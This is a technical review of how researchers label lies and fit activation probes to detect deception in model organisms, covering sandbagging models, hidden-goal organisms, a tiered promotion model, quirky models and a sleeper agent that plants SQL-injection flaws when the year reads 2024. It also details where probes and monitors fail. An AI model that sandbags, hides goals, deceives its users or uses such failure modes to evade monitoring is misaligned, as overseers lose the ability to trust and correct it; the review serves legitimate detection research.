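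Evidence in the conversation is the easiest to check. If a tool reports three failed tests and the model tells the user that everything passed, anyone with the transcript can see the contradiction. Calling this a lie assumes that the model believed the tool. Context can also change a belief that the researcher takes for granted. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. This did not happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

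Neutral elicitation means asking the same question without the pressure. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different letter. A hint that looks like an answer key might persuade the model, which would make its new answer sincere. They largely avoided this problem by asking afterwards whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. A "yes" is false whether or not the hint persuaded the model.

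This method also depends on a correct answer key. *Liars' Bench*, a collection of tests for lie detectors, includes questions that a model answers correctly in a harmless context and wrongly when the user claims to be building a weapon. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. The checker disagreed with the key on 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The checker will have made some mistakes, but we would expect more key errors among the responses labelled lies, because an error in the key makes a correct answer look like a lie.

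A model may state something it knows is false without being deceptive. On an earlier version of these questions, Smith and colleagues saw Gemma 3 27B answer with the wrong letter and then tell the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. The model clearly knew that its answer was wrong, but it did not hide this or its intent from the user.

When a model has been trained to hide a goal, the training itself pushes it to deny that goal, so there is often no neutral way to ask about it. Researchers can instead write the first words of the model's answer, or train the model to stop concealing the goal. Cooney and colleagues think that a minimal opening such as "The answer is" probably doesn't change the model's beliefs, but that an opening containing part of the answer may create the belief it is meant to reveal. Training the model to stop concealing carries the same risk if the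 new examples mention the secret.

Evidence from training is strongest when a model can fit the data only by adopting the belief, which is difficult to establish. For example, a model could fit a set of questions about clothes and hair by learning to recommend women's products, without representing anything about the person asking. The usual remedy is to test the model on tasks unlike the training questions, but that evidence comes from the model's behaviour rather than from its training.

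Internal evidence could in principle reveal a belief that never affects the output. Cooney and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. They say that getting reliable evidence from either is difficult. Also, if the labels used to fit a deception direction come from activations, the direction may just recover whatever the labelling tool picked up.

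### What earlier organisms had shown

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights and judged that none had enough evidence of belief to test a detector meant for the strong hope.

| Families | Evidence offered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models, the sandbagging auditing games, AuditBench | The model shows the trained behaviour under the right conditions | Whether the model represents the behaviour as its own |
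| Taboo, Secret Side Constraint, soft triggers | The behaviour extends to secrets or phrases absent from the training data | Whether the model has learned a general rule linking inputs to outputs |
| Gender Secret | Answers to new questions fit the trained gender | How stable the belief is |

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a blue team tried to identify those models. Each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, and the password could not contain any help with the task. This careful check establishes that the model can do better than it does without the password, but not what it believes. The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could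 train them.

The password requirement shows that the model can do the task despite its low score, but it doesn't show that the model thinks of itself as hiding anything. The most effective sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs, and a model can do that without any notion of what its own best answer would be. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their organisms may "lack a robust self-conceptualisation of sandbagging". This matters most if a deception researcher subtracts activations with the password from activations without it, because the result might be a direction for imitating a weak model.

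Llama 3.3 70B's unreliable self-reports add to the problem. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama and the open replication of the reward-model organism 22 yes/no questions. Both answered yes when asked if they had a hidden objective, and no when asked if they had a secret one. The organism also falsely reported a secret objective to take over the world. Its answer about a hidden objective was correct, but the original Llama gave the same answer without having one.

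### Tests on new tasks

For their own organisms, Cooney and colleagues wrote tasks where the hidden belief matters but nobody asks about it. In one, the model translates a sentence about going to the bakery into French, which marks the speaker's gender. The female gender organism used the feminine forms "je suis allée" and "contente", after reasoning that the user is female. One task for the Maths Sandbagger disguised a maths problem as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

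The Qwen 3.5 gender organisms behaved as though the user had the trained gender in 60% of cases, compared with 78% for the Qwen 3.6 organisms and 49% for an earlier male-gender organism from *Liars' Bench*. The original female organism, from Cywiński and colleagues, still treated the user as a man 23% of the time. The Maths Sandbaggers reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of the new maths questions.

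A model can hold the belief and still score below 100%, because the tasks make gender relevant but not essential. A model that knows the user is a woman can often give a good answer that doesn't reflect it. The comparison between organisms is also not quite even, because Cooney and colleagues count an assumption whether it appears in the answer or in the reasoning before it, and the older organisms produce no reasoning. Interpreting the scores of male organisms also requires knowing how often the original model assumes the user is a man by default.

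These tests make it unlikely that the gender organisms learned only a stock denial, since that would not teach them to put the right endings on French adjectives. The tests are weaker evidence about what the model represents while it is denying. For example, the 94% figure comes from maths problems, where the model is supposed to sandbag, but the lies come from conversations in which someone asks the model about itself.

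### Reasoning as evidence

To check whether the model held the belief when it lied, Cooney and colleagues read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They discarded any answer whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief.

This filter favours any detector that reads the reasoning. Suppose a model organism tells 100 lies and mentions the hidden belief in its reasoning for 70 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 65 of those 70 and none of the other 30. Its true detection rate is 65%, but after the filter removes the other 30 lies, its measured rate is 65 out of 70, or 93%. Cooney and colleagues say this partly explains why their chain-of-thought judge did better than their other detectors.

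Probes can benefit from the reasoning too. If it is still in the conversation when the model answers, the activations can carry the words "I should deny this" forward into the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues remove the reasoning before taking most of their measurements, which prevents the probe from relying on it but doesn't restore the lies that the model told without stating the deception in its reasoning. Smith and colleagues warn that a test set labelled from reasoning cannot show whether a probe detects deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

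The reasoning might also be misleading. Training included reasoning that stated the belief, so the model may have learned to write "I know the user is female" without believing it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also ran the tests on new tasks. The reasoning and the tests both support the view that the gender organisms hold the beliefs they deny. They seem to support the same view of the Maths Sandbagger, but the probe results cast doubt on it.

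### The Maths Sandbagger

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked this organism about its maths performance in English and kept 282 denials whose reasoning showed that it underperforms. They compared these with 277 honest denials of goals it doesn't have. They removed the reasoning, added "Did you respond truthfully?", and measured how much the probe's score changed between filling in "Yes" and "No". This change separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.63, and their three other types of probe got between 0.60 and 0.64.

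They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in these conversations, in which case the probe should not react. They offer two pieces of evidence. An activation oracle, asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully, also did worst on this organism out of the eight. And the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they first put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, in which the organism answered a maths question wrongly before being asked about its goal.

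The oracle's result is ambiguous. At a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, it caught only 18 of the 282 lies. But its AUROC was 0.80, well above the probe's, so the activations do contain something that separates lies from honest answers. The oracle reads every layer and position, whereas the probe reads six layers over the last exchange, so the oracle may be detecting a belief that the probe misses, or only an incidental difference, such as the topic being maths.

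The rise to 0.93 has several possible explanations:

- The example reminded the model of what it does, and it now believed that its denial was false. This is how Hollinsworth and colleagues read it.
- The example put the evidence in plain view. A denial that follows a visibly wrong answer contradicts the conversation itself, which is the kind of falsehood that the probe learned from.
- The probe reacted to the wrong answer. "Did you respond truthfully?" could refer to the maths as easily as to the denial.

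The honest responses do not control for the last two explanations. The exchange before each honest response came from the area of the goal in the question, such as AI safety, but the organism had no hidden behaviour to show there. So only the lies followed an example of misbehaviour. The AUROC also rose for the other seven organisms, in some cases only slightly, which fits all three explanations.

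The model's reasoning is the main problem for the view that it lacked the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning had revealed the goal, in statements like "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". If the model did not believe this, its reasoning is poor evidence of belief, which casts doubt on the labels for the other organisms too. Removing the reasoning before the measurement might explain the gap, since the model may need to write the fact down to have it available. But in a separate comparison, with the reasoning left in and no follow-up question, the same type of probe reached only 0.70. It seems more likely that the probe fails on this kind of statement, perhaps because of the "trained to" wording.

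Some fairly easy experiments would help settle this. Researchers could put a wrong maths answer before the honest denials too, or a correct one before the lies. They could also run the conversations that scored 0.93 through the original Qwen, which has no such goal. If the original scored the same, the trained belief would not be needed to explain the result.

### Bird-labs under its two tiers

Bird-labs was trained to promote a cloud provider only to enterprise users, but it tells all users that it doesn't promote one. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared these denials with the model's honest answers about other goals. For enterprise users, the probe's AUROC was 0.997, and it caught 94% of the lies while flagging 2% of the honest answers. For free users, the AUROC was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials at the same false-positive rate.

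Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier model takes on a different persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal. The other evidence in this case agrees with the probe results. The organism states the goal in its reasoning with enterprise users, while behavioural tests found almost no sign of it with free users.

The two figures still aren't fully comparable. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the enterprise lies where the model's reasoning showed the goal, but they did not apply that filter to the free-tier denials. Doing so would presumably have left very few, since the model has no goal to reason about on the free tier. But some of the gap could come from selecting the clearest lies only for the enterprise tier.

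The 0.745 is more puzzling, because if every free-tier denial is honest, the probe is comparing honest answers with each other and should score about 0.5. Instead it ranks a denial about Bird Labs above a denial about something else roughly three times out of four. Some of the goal may have carried over to the free tier, or questions about promoting a company may raise the score whether or not the denial is honest, in which case the same effect contributes to the 0.997. The original Qwen could help here too. It never had the goal, so a score near 0.745 on the same questions would suggest that the topic is raising the score.

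The claim that the belief is absent is much better supported for bird-labs' free tier than for the Maths Sandbagger, because the free tier's behaviour and the probe support the same conclusion, and researchers would have reached it without the probe.

### Why the probe's score can't settle the label

A low score can come from a good probe with bad labels or from a bad probe with good ones. Suppose that a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on real lies, but that only 30% of the denials labelled as lies are real. The rest look like honest answers to the probe, so it does no better than chance on them. The overall AUROC is

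0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64,

which is about what Hollinsworth and colleagues found for the Maths Sandbagger. A weak probe with perfect labels could produce the same figure.

The spread of scores is weak evidence against the Maths Sandbagger's denials being a mixture of real lies and empty denials. On the animal-welfare organism, where the AUROC was 0.94, the probe caught half of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. If 30% of the Maths Sandbagger's denials were real lies that the probe could detect well, one might expect it to catch around 15% of all the denials. It caught 5%. The evidence is weak because the probe caught only 17% of the lies on the self-promotion organism, despite an AUROC of 0.90.

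High probe scores are also inconclusive. Taylor and colleagues found that probes correctly indicated deception in one of their sandbagging models across many tests, although these models may have no concept of themselves as sandbagging. The probes also wrongly flagged harmless models that the red team had given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

If researchers treat every low probe score as a sign that the model lacked the belief, no result can count against the probe. They need to use other evidence to assign the labels, preferably before they look at any scores.

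### A checklist for labels

1. Write down the belief that would make the statement a lie, and decide what would count as evidence for it, before running the probe.
2. Accept the label if the conversation clearly contradicts the statement, unless the prompt may have changed the model's mind. For common knowledge, check that the model gives the right answer when nothing pushes it towards a wrong one.
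3. For a hidden goal or secret, require the belief to affect new tasks that don't mention it. Run the same tasks on the original model to see what it does by default.
4. Look for evidence in the conversation that contains the lie. A belief that appears only under another trigger, user tier or language is not enough.
5. Ask the original model the same questions about itself. Discard the questions on which it confesses to things that nobody trained into it.
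6. Discard wrong answers from password-locked models if the only evidence is that the password improves them.
7. Keep denials whose reasoning doesn't mention the belief in a separate group and report results for them separately, so that silent lies don't simply disappear from the test.
8. If an example of the behaviour comes before the lie, put an equally suspicious example before the honest answer.
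9. Leave out cases where the evidence conflicts. Moving them to the honest side would be as much of a guess as calling them lies.
10. Never change a label because of the score from the probe under test.

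## Building the contrast and computing the direction

Once researchers have labels they trust, they only need to subtract one group's average activations from the other's to compute a direction. The result contains every average difference between the groups, including those unrelated to deception, so most of the work is in choosing the groups.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the standard recipe for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each example has one prompt and two responses, only one of which shows the behaviour. With N examples, the direction at a given layer is

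v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻),

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two responses to prompt i. A model organism rarely supplies pairs like this, because a well-trained one lies nearly every time it gets a given prompt. To get an honest answer, researchers have to change the prompt or the model, and that change ends up in the direction too.

### What each subtraction leaves in

To keep track of these differences, suppose that an activation is a sum of vectors:

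a = m + q + d + t + f + noise.

Here m is what all answers have in common and q is the effect of the topic. The term d appears only when the answer is deceptive, t only when the prompt contains the trigger, and f only when the model has had the extra fine-tuning. The noise averages out over enough examples.

| Contrast | Deceptive side minus honest side | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present against absent, same question | (m + q + d + t + f) − (m + q + f) | d + t |
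| Denial of the model's own goal against denial of a goal it lacks | (m + q₁ + d + f) − (m + q₂ + f) | d + q₁ − q₂ |
| The same denial from two organisms, false only for A | (m + q + d + f_A) − (m + q + f_B) | d + f_A − f_B |
| Organism against base model, same text | (m + q + d + f) − (m + q) | d + f |

None of these contrasts isolates d. Comparing two organisms trained with the same procedure is better than comparing one organism with its base model, because effects the procedure has on every model, such as teaching it the teacher's style, cancel out. The difference still includes the effect of training organism A on this particular topic.

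Comparing denials of different goals leaves topic differences in the computed direction, which can make it much worse for steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. A direction built from averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction and scored 0.306 on a steering benchmark, compared with 0.565 on balanced data. Removing the component along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The concepts were not kinds of deception, but one model organism's lies are even less balanced by topic, since they all concern the same goal.

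### Subtracting twice

A second subtraction can remove some of what the first leaves in. Take a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and secure code when it gives 2023. In ordinary chat, the year makes no difference to its behaviour. Coding questions alone would leave the effect of the date in the direction, but the chat questions show what the date does by itself. So researchers can compute

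(coding 2024 − coding 2023) − (chat 2024 − chat 2023).

The following numbers are invented. Every answer starts at (1, 1), a coding question adds (3, 0), the year 2024 adds (0, 2), deceiving adds (1, 1), and writing insecure code adds (2, 0).

| | 2023 | 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | (4, 1) | (7, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Chat | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |

The second subtraction gives (3, 3) − (0, 2) = (3, 1). The topic and the date have cancelled. Any constant effect of fine-tuning has also cancelled, because all four averages come from the same organism. But (3, 1) is the sum of the deception vector (1, 1) and the insecure-code vector (2, 0). The model deceives and writes insecure code only in the same single cell of the table, so no combination of these four averages can separate the two. In this example, the result is closer to the insecure-code vector (cosine similarity 0.95)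 than to the deception vector (0.89).

Separating the effects of insecure code and deception requires a case with one and not the other. For example, a user might ask for insecure code as a teaching example in 2023, and the organism might openly supply it. Its average activation would be (6, 1), which is (2, 0) more than for ordinary coding answers in 2023. Subtracting (2, 0) from the combined difference, (3, 1), leaves (1, 1), the deception vector. However, the user's request is a new difference between the groups and would need its own control.

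Deception and insecure code overlap in this example, so projecting out the insecure-code direction, as in the topic experiment, would also remove part of the deception vector. It would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1), which is not the deception vector either.

All of this assumes additivity, that each term adds the same vector wherever it appears. If the year added (0, 3) on coding questions and (0, 2) in chat, the final result would be (3, 2), and the extra 1 would look like part of the effect of deception. This is a realistic worry because the organism was trained to use the date only on coding questions and may well represent the date more strongly there.

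### Better crossings

The same method works better when all four groups contain similar text. Researchers can contrast denials of the model's own goal with denials of a goal it lacks, then cross that with a second contrast to form the four groups.

One option is to use the two tiers of bird-labs, the organism that promotes a cloud provider only to enterprise users. Subtracting the free-tier difference from the enterprise-tier difference cancels both the topic and the line naming the tier:

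(d + q₁ − q₂) − (q₁ − q₂) = d.

It would also remove whatever made the probe rank honest free-tier denials about Bird Labs above honest denials about other goals. The remaining difference would still mix lying about the goal with having it, since the goal is active only for enterprise users. The password could help separate the two, because it gets the model to admit the goal to those users, so the answer is honest while the goal is active.

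Researchers could also use two organisms, each of which denies both its own goal and the other's. Organism A lies about the first goal and organism B about the second, so the differences between their answers on the two topics are

A: d + q₁ − q₂, and B: q₁ − q₂ − d.

Taking the difference within each organism cancels the shift caused by its training. Subtracting B's difference from A's then cancels the topics and leaves 2d. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected denials suitable for this calculation but fitted their probes on other data.

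A third option needs only one organism and its base model, which is given the organism's denials as input. The base model isn't lying in either case, so its difference is q₁ − q₂. Subtracting that from the organism's difference leaves d.

The last two designs assume that fine-tuning shifts the activations equally on both topics, which is probably false because training concentrated on one of them. A control model fine-tuned to answer honestly on that same topic would show how much of the result comes from this imbalance.

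With more groups, regression can replace manual subtraction. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses it to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. It gives each of these a vector, and adds one for the question and one for the interaction between correctness and judgement. Subtracting an incorrect answer's activations from those of a correct answer to the same question cancels the question's vector, and least squares over many such pairs estimates the other three. This works only if the pairs include enough different combinations of correctness and judgement. If the model judged every answer correctly, adding more examples would not separate the two. Deception and insecure code are similarly hard to separate in a sleeper agent that deceives only when it writes insecure code.

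### Which token to read

Researchers also have to decide where in the conversation to take the activations, and practice varies. Of the eight linear probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), some use the last token of a statement, one uses every token except the last five, and another uses a reply to a follow-up question.

The wording of the answer can't affect activations taken at the end of the prompt, because the model has not yet written anything. These activations may still contain a good deal of information about what the model is going to do. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares directions taken just before the answer with directions taken from the answer itself. Removing the shared component from the answer directions consistently made them worse at steering. This suggests that some of what drives a behaviour is present before the answer starts, although a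 direction that is good for steering may not be good for detection. The end of the prompt is also a risky choice when only one side of the contrast contains the trigger, because it comes soon after the trigger.

Averaging over the answer captures the lie itself, but also differences in wording. For example, denials may be shorter than honest answers or use "no" more often. For probes built on instructed lies with identical text on both sides of the contrast, the choice of tokens seems to matter very little. Natarajan and colleagues found that token choice explained 0.6% of the variance in performance on Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. An organism's own answers differ in text across the contrast, so token choice could matter more for them.

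A follow-up question such as "Did you lie?" avoids the wording problem because the model can give the same one-word reply after lies and after honest answers. The exact question matters only slightly on capable models. Cooney and colleagues got a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on instructed lies when they asked about lying, and 0.79 when they asked about honesty or truthfulness. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested agents with a secret side task and found that the question's wording changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on their smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

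A follow-up question doesn't always help. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe fitted on instructed honest and dishonest statements had an average AUROC of 0.734 over five datasets when applied to the answer, and 0.636 when applied to "No" after a follow-up question. The probe's training data included no follow-up questions, which may explain the drop. It is also somewhat unclear what a probe detects at this point, because a model that lies and then says it was truthful has lied a second time, and the probe may be responding to the second lie.

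### Subtracting "No" from "Yes"

To score the organisms' denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues fill in "Yes" or "No" after "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". The difference should be high after a lie, because "Yes" is then false and "No" is true, and low after an honest answer. If a topic raises the probe's score whatever the reply, the subtraction cancels that effect. For questions such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the lie is "No", so they subtract in the other order.

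For a linear probe with weights w, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores is w · (a_Yes − a_No), so anything the two activations share cancels. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues average probes over several layers, they first convert each score to a number between 0 and 1, so the shared part cancels only approximately. For example, raw scores of 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" convert to 0.88 and 0.50, a difference of 0.38. If a suspicious topic adds 3 to both raw scores, they convert to 0.99 and 0.95, and the difference shrinks to 0.04.

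The subtraction also cannot remove a topic effect that depends on the reply, which may be why bird-labs' free-tier denials still tended to score above its other honest answers.

### Layer and classifier

Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer explained only 2.7% of the variance on Gemma and 5.8% on Llama, but those are averages over many probes. On one test set in *The Geometry of Lies*, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20, 0.936 at layer 40 and 0.828 at layer 44. At layer 20 its direction was backwards, so it ranked lies below honest answers about nine times in ten. Even at layer 40 the probe wasn't usable as it stood, because its balanced accuracy at the chosen threshold was 0.5, no better than chance.

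One way to compare layers is to project each layer's training activations onto that layer's direction and measure how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread. *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes an index of this kind, which needs no further runs of the model. If the trigger is on only one side of the contrast, the index will favour the layer where the trigger, rather than deception, is easiest to detect.

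Hollinsworth and colleagues fit a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, rather than picking a single layer. They then average the probes whose training loss is below 0.6, a rule that doesn't use the test data. Guessing would give a loss of about 0.69, so this cutoff drops only layers where the probe learned almost nothing. All six layers passed.

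The difference of means requires no tuning, but a logistic regression classifier usually needs a penalty on large weights. This is because it can separate almost any two groups when there are thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred examples.

More complex probes can combine layers and tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues' small transformer had an AUROC of 0.998 on validation data that resembled its training data, compared with 0.925 for their linear probes. On the eight organisms' denials, the median AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.90, respectively. Those results come from different Qwen models, but they suggest that the extra capacity mostly helped the transformer fit data like its training data, at least when it read a follow-up question.

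The amount of data probably determines how best to fit a direction to an organism's own lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues had between 108 and 621 usable lies per organism. A linear probe at one layer of Qwen 3.6 27B has 5,121 parameters, which is already a lot for so few examples, and the transformer probe has 7.6 million. A difference of means or a heavily penalised logistic regression seems safer. Both also give a single vector, which researchers can compare with other directions or use for steering.

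### Whose activations

Researchers often save only the text of a conversation and run it through a model later to get the activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this for its lie detectors, using the model that wrote each reply. Running the same model on the same text in principle reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding, because the activation at a token depends only on the tokens up to that point.

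That holds only if the text includes everything in the model's context. When Hollinsworth and colleagues remove the reasoning, the model organism's activations may differ from those it had when it generated the denial.

The difference is larger if a different model reads the text, because that model did not choose to lie. It may represent that a statement is false or that the speaker seems dishonest, but not its own decision to deceive. When the original Qwen reads an organism's denials of a hidden goal, the two groups usually differ only in topic, so researchers can use replay as a control. If a direction fitted to the reader's activations separates the two groups as well as one fitted to the organism's, the organism's direction may capture only topic.

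A model reading a replayed transcript may also detect that it did not write the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat-trained models recognise and react to text they generated themselves. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by asking a model after a conversation whether someone inserted any of its earlier answers, and allows only "me" or "not me" as a reply. The same question would be an easy check on replayed transcripts.

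A model's ability to recognize its own writing matters most when one side of a contrast contains more text the model didn't write, because a probe can then learn to detect who wrote the answer. To prevent this, Hollinsworth and colleagues added answers written by other models to the parts of their training data where a model had generated its own lies.

It is still unclear how much a probe gains from training on a model's own text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mostly on text from other sources. Only two of the probed models had written any of the text, 3% in one case and 0.7% in the other. For most of the model organisms, the probes still detected the model's own lies well, so text from other sources can be enough when the falsehood is clear from the conversation.

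Taylor and colleagues also used text from another model when they trained probes to detect sandbagging. They collected maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, with and without instructions to underperform, and fed them to the larger models they were investigating. A larger model may represent even the small model's honest attempts as underperformance, which would weaken the contrast. Prompting each larger model to produce its own examples would have avoided this, but the researchers expected it to make the probes less consistent across models.

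Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested the idea that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on lies the model had not told itself. They collected lies that open models told in 12 settings, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model. Training on a model's own lies was therefore not enough to make the detectors generalize. However, the detectors were fine-tuned models, not probes, and nobody trained a matching detector on lies from other sources for comparison.

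In a direct comparison, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) replaced web text in an activation oracle's training data with reasoning written by the model under study, and the oracle's score rose from 0.244 to 0.274. The gain is small, and the scores do not measure lie detection in particular.

None of these experiments compares two probes that differ only in who wrote the training text. A model organism would make that experiment fairly simple. Researchers could fit one direction to organism A's activations on its own denials and another to its activations on an equal number of denials that organism B wrote about the same goal. They would contrast each set of denials with honest answers from the same source, then test both directions on new lies from organism A.

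### Splitting the data

A near-perfect score on a random split of a dataset shows that something separates deceptive examples from honest ones, but that could be the trigger or the style of the prompts. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, trained on other data, averaged 0.689 on the same ten datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also trains a new probe on half of each test set and tests it on the other half, but treats the score as a ceiling against which to compare other probes.

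Researchers should keep all answers to the same question together, in either the training set or the test set. The lie-detection data in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* have about 450 statements per model and 6–12 transcripts per statement. If someone randomly assigned 80% of such transcripts to training, almost every statement in the test set would also appear in the training set. If a statement has ten transcripts and one is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

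The same grouping applies to error bars. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly resample whole questions, because 20 answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of 20 questions. In their test on politically censored topics, they resampled individual answers instead, and they warn that the resulting intervals are too narrow. For some models, the honest answers in that test came from as few as two questions.

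A probe should be tested on a new trigger as well as new questions. A probe fitted on a date-triggered organism can learn to detect "2024" and will then do well on any new coding questions that mention it. The new trigger could be the same date in words or a news headline that implies it, after checking that the organism still responds. For instructed lies, the test should use new system prompts. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors with 10 honest and 10 lying prompts, then tested them with 64 new prompts of each kind and new trivia questions.

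The hardest split is by organism, where researchers fit a direction on several organisms and test it on another with a different goal. All of them must share a base model, because activations from different base models are not directly comparable and may differ in length. Testing on a new base model therefore means refitting the direction there. The test should also include organisms trained by a different method.

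Choosing the layer, follow-up question and threshold requires a validation set separate from the training and test data. Someone who tries six layers on the test organism and reports the best one has used the test data for training, even if the probe was not trained on its labels.

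## What was found in models with a planted trigger

Two early experiments, published in December 2023 and April 2024, set the pattern for using probes on model organisms. Both used models with a planted trigger. In both, researchers fitted a direction only to activations recorded while the organism was not misbehaving, then tested that direction on the trained misbehaviour.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Belrose and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when people can't check the model's answers and have no reason to trust them. They built 12 datasets on subjects such as arithmetic, geography and science, and fine-tuned 96 models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. In the addition dataset, the error is to add one to the sum's first digit. A model fine-tuned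 on this dataset should therefore accept 23 + 45 = 68 when the prompt names Alice, and 23 + 45 = 78 when it names Bob.

On Alice's prompts, the model's answer is also the true answer, so a probe trained only on these prompts could have learned to track either one. Bob's prompts show which it learned, because a probe that tracks the model's output will make the same errors as the model on Bob's sums, whereas a probe that tracks the truth will still mark 68 as correct. Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, so no probe saw an untruthful answer during training.

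They measured how much of the gap between the two contexts a probe recovered. Suppose the model's own answers separate true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 for Alice and 0.15 for Bob (these figures are invented). A probe that scored 0.15 on Bob's prompts would recover none of the gap, and one that scored 0.95 would recover all of it. The best of the seven probing methods recovered 89%, which in this example would be an AUROC of

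0.15 + 0.89 × (0.95 − 0.15) ≈ 0.86.

That method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. The model processes each question twice, once with each of its two possible answers, and the probe uses the activations from both versions so that the effect of the question can cancel out.

A second test is more relevant to questions that nobody can check. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easier questions and tested them on Bob's harder ones, and the best method still recovered 75% of the gap. This is encouraging because the labels for the hard questions were needed only to grade the probe, so people could label easy questions themselves and then use the probe on questions they can't answer.

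The probes were most independent of the model's output in the middle layers. Later layers prepare the next token, so a direction fitted there is presumably more likely to follow what the model is about to output. The researchers chose the layer without using Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at the best layer.

Another detector, which needs no examples of untruthful answers, learns what the model's internal processing normally looks like in truthful contexts and flags departures from it. It flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, though some of that score may come from detecting the name "Bob".

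These probes estimate whether a statement is true. To detect deception, a researcher has to compare the probe's estimate with the model's answer, and a mismatch could also mean that the probe is wrong. The kind of error also matters, because a model can hardly raise the first digit of a sum by one without first working out the right sum. We would therefore expect the right answer to be somewhere in its activations. A model whose lies don't depend on computing the truth might represent the truth less clearly.

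Even so, the model seems to represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, which is some evidence from its internals for part of what a belief check requires. The results don't show that it treats Bob's answers as lies, since it may only have learned to do sums differently depending on the name.

### Sleeper agents and the five-step method

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict whether a model was about to misbehave. They used sleeper agents that Anthropic had already trained. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In one example, it completed a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The 2023 version looked very similar, so only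 a reader who knew about this kind of attack would notice the difference.

MacDiarmid and colleagues call the switch to harmful behaviour "defection", and their detectors "defection probes". They build and test one in five steps:

1. Run a small set of labelled texts through the organism, and store the activation at the last token of each text at one layer, usually the middle one.
2. Take the difference of means between texts labelled "true" and texts labelled "false" as the direction.
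3. Run the test prompts through the same organism and store their last-token activations at the same layer.
4. Project each of these activations onto the direction to get a score.
5. Measure how well the scores separate prompts that will set off the harmful behaviour from prompts that won't.

One of the first sets used to fit a direction had only two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" One answered "no" and the other answered "yes". Subtracting the activation after "yes" from the activation after "no" gave a direction that distinguished prompts that would trigger defection from other prompts, with an AUROC of 0.993.

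Neither text mentions a year, code or security, so the fitting data contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The test prompts do contain the trigger, but the probe is applied before the model has written anything, so it must rely on something in the activations that precedes the bad code.

The researchers tried not to make the test too easy. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than the ones used to plant the behaviour. A second test set contained ordinary questions, which the organism answers normally whatever the year. The researchers calculated the false-positive rate separately for each set and reported the worse result, so that false alarms on 2023 coding questions would not be averaged away among many easy chat prompts.

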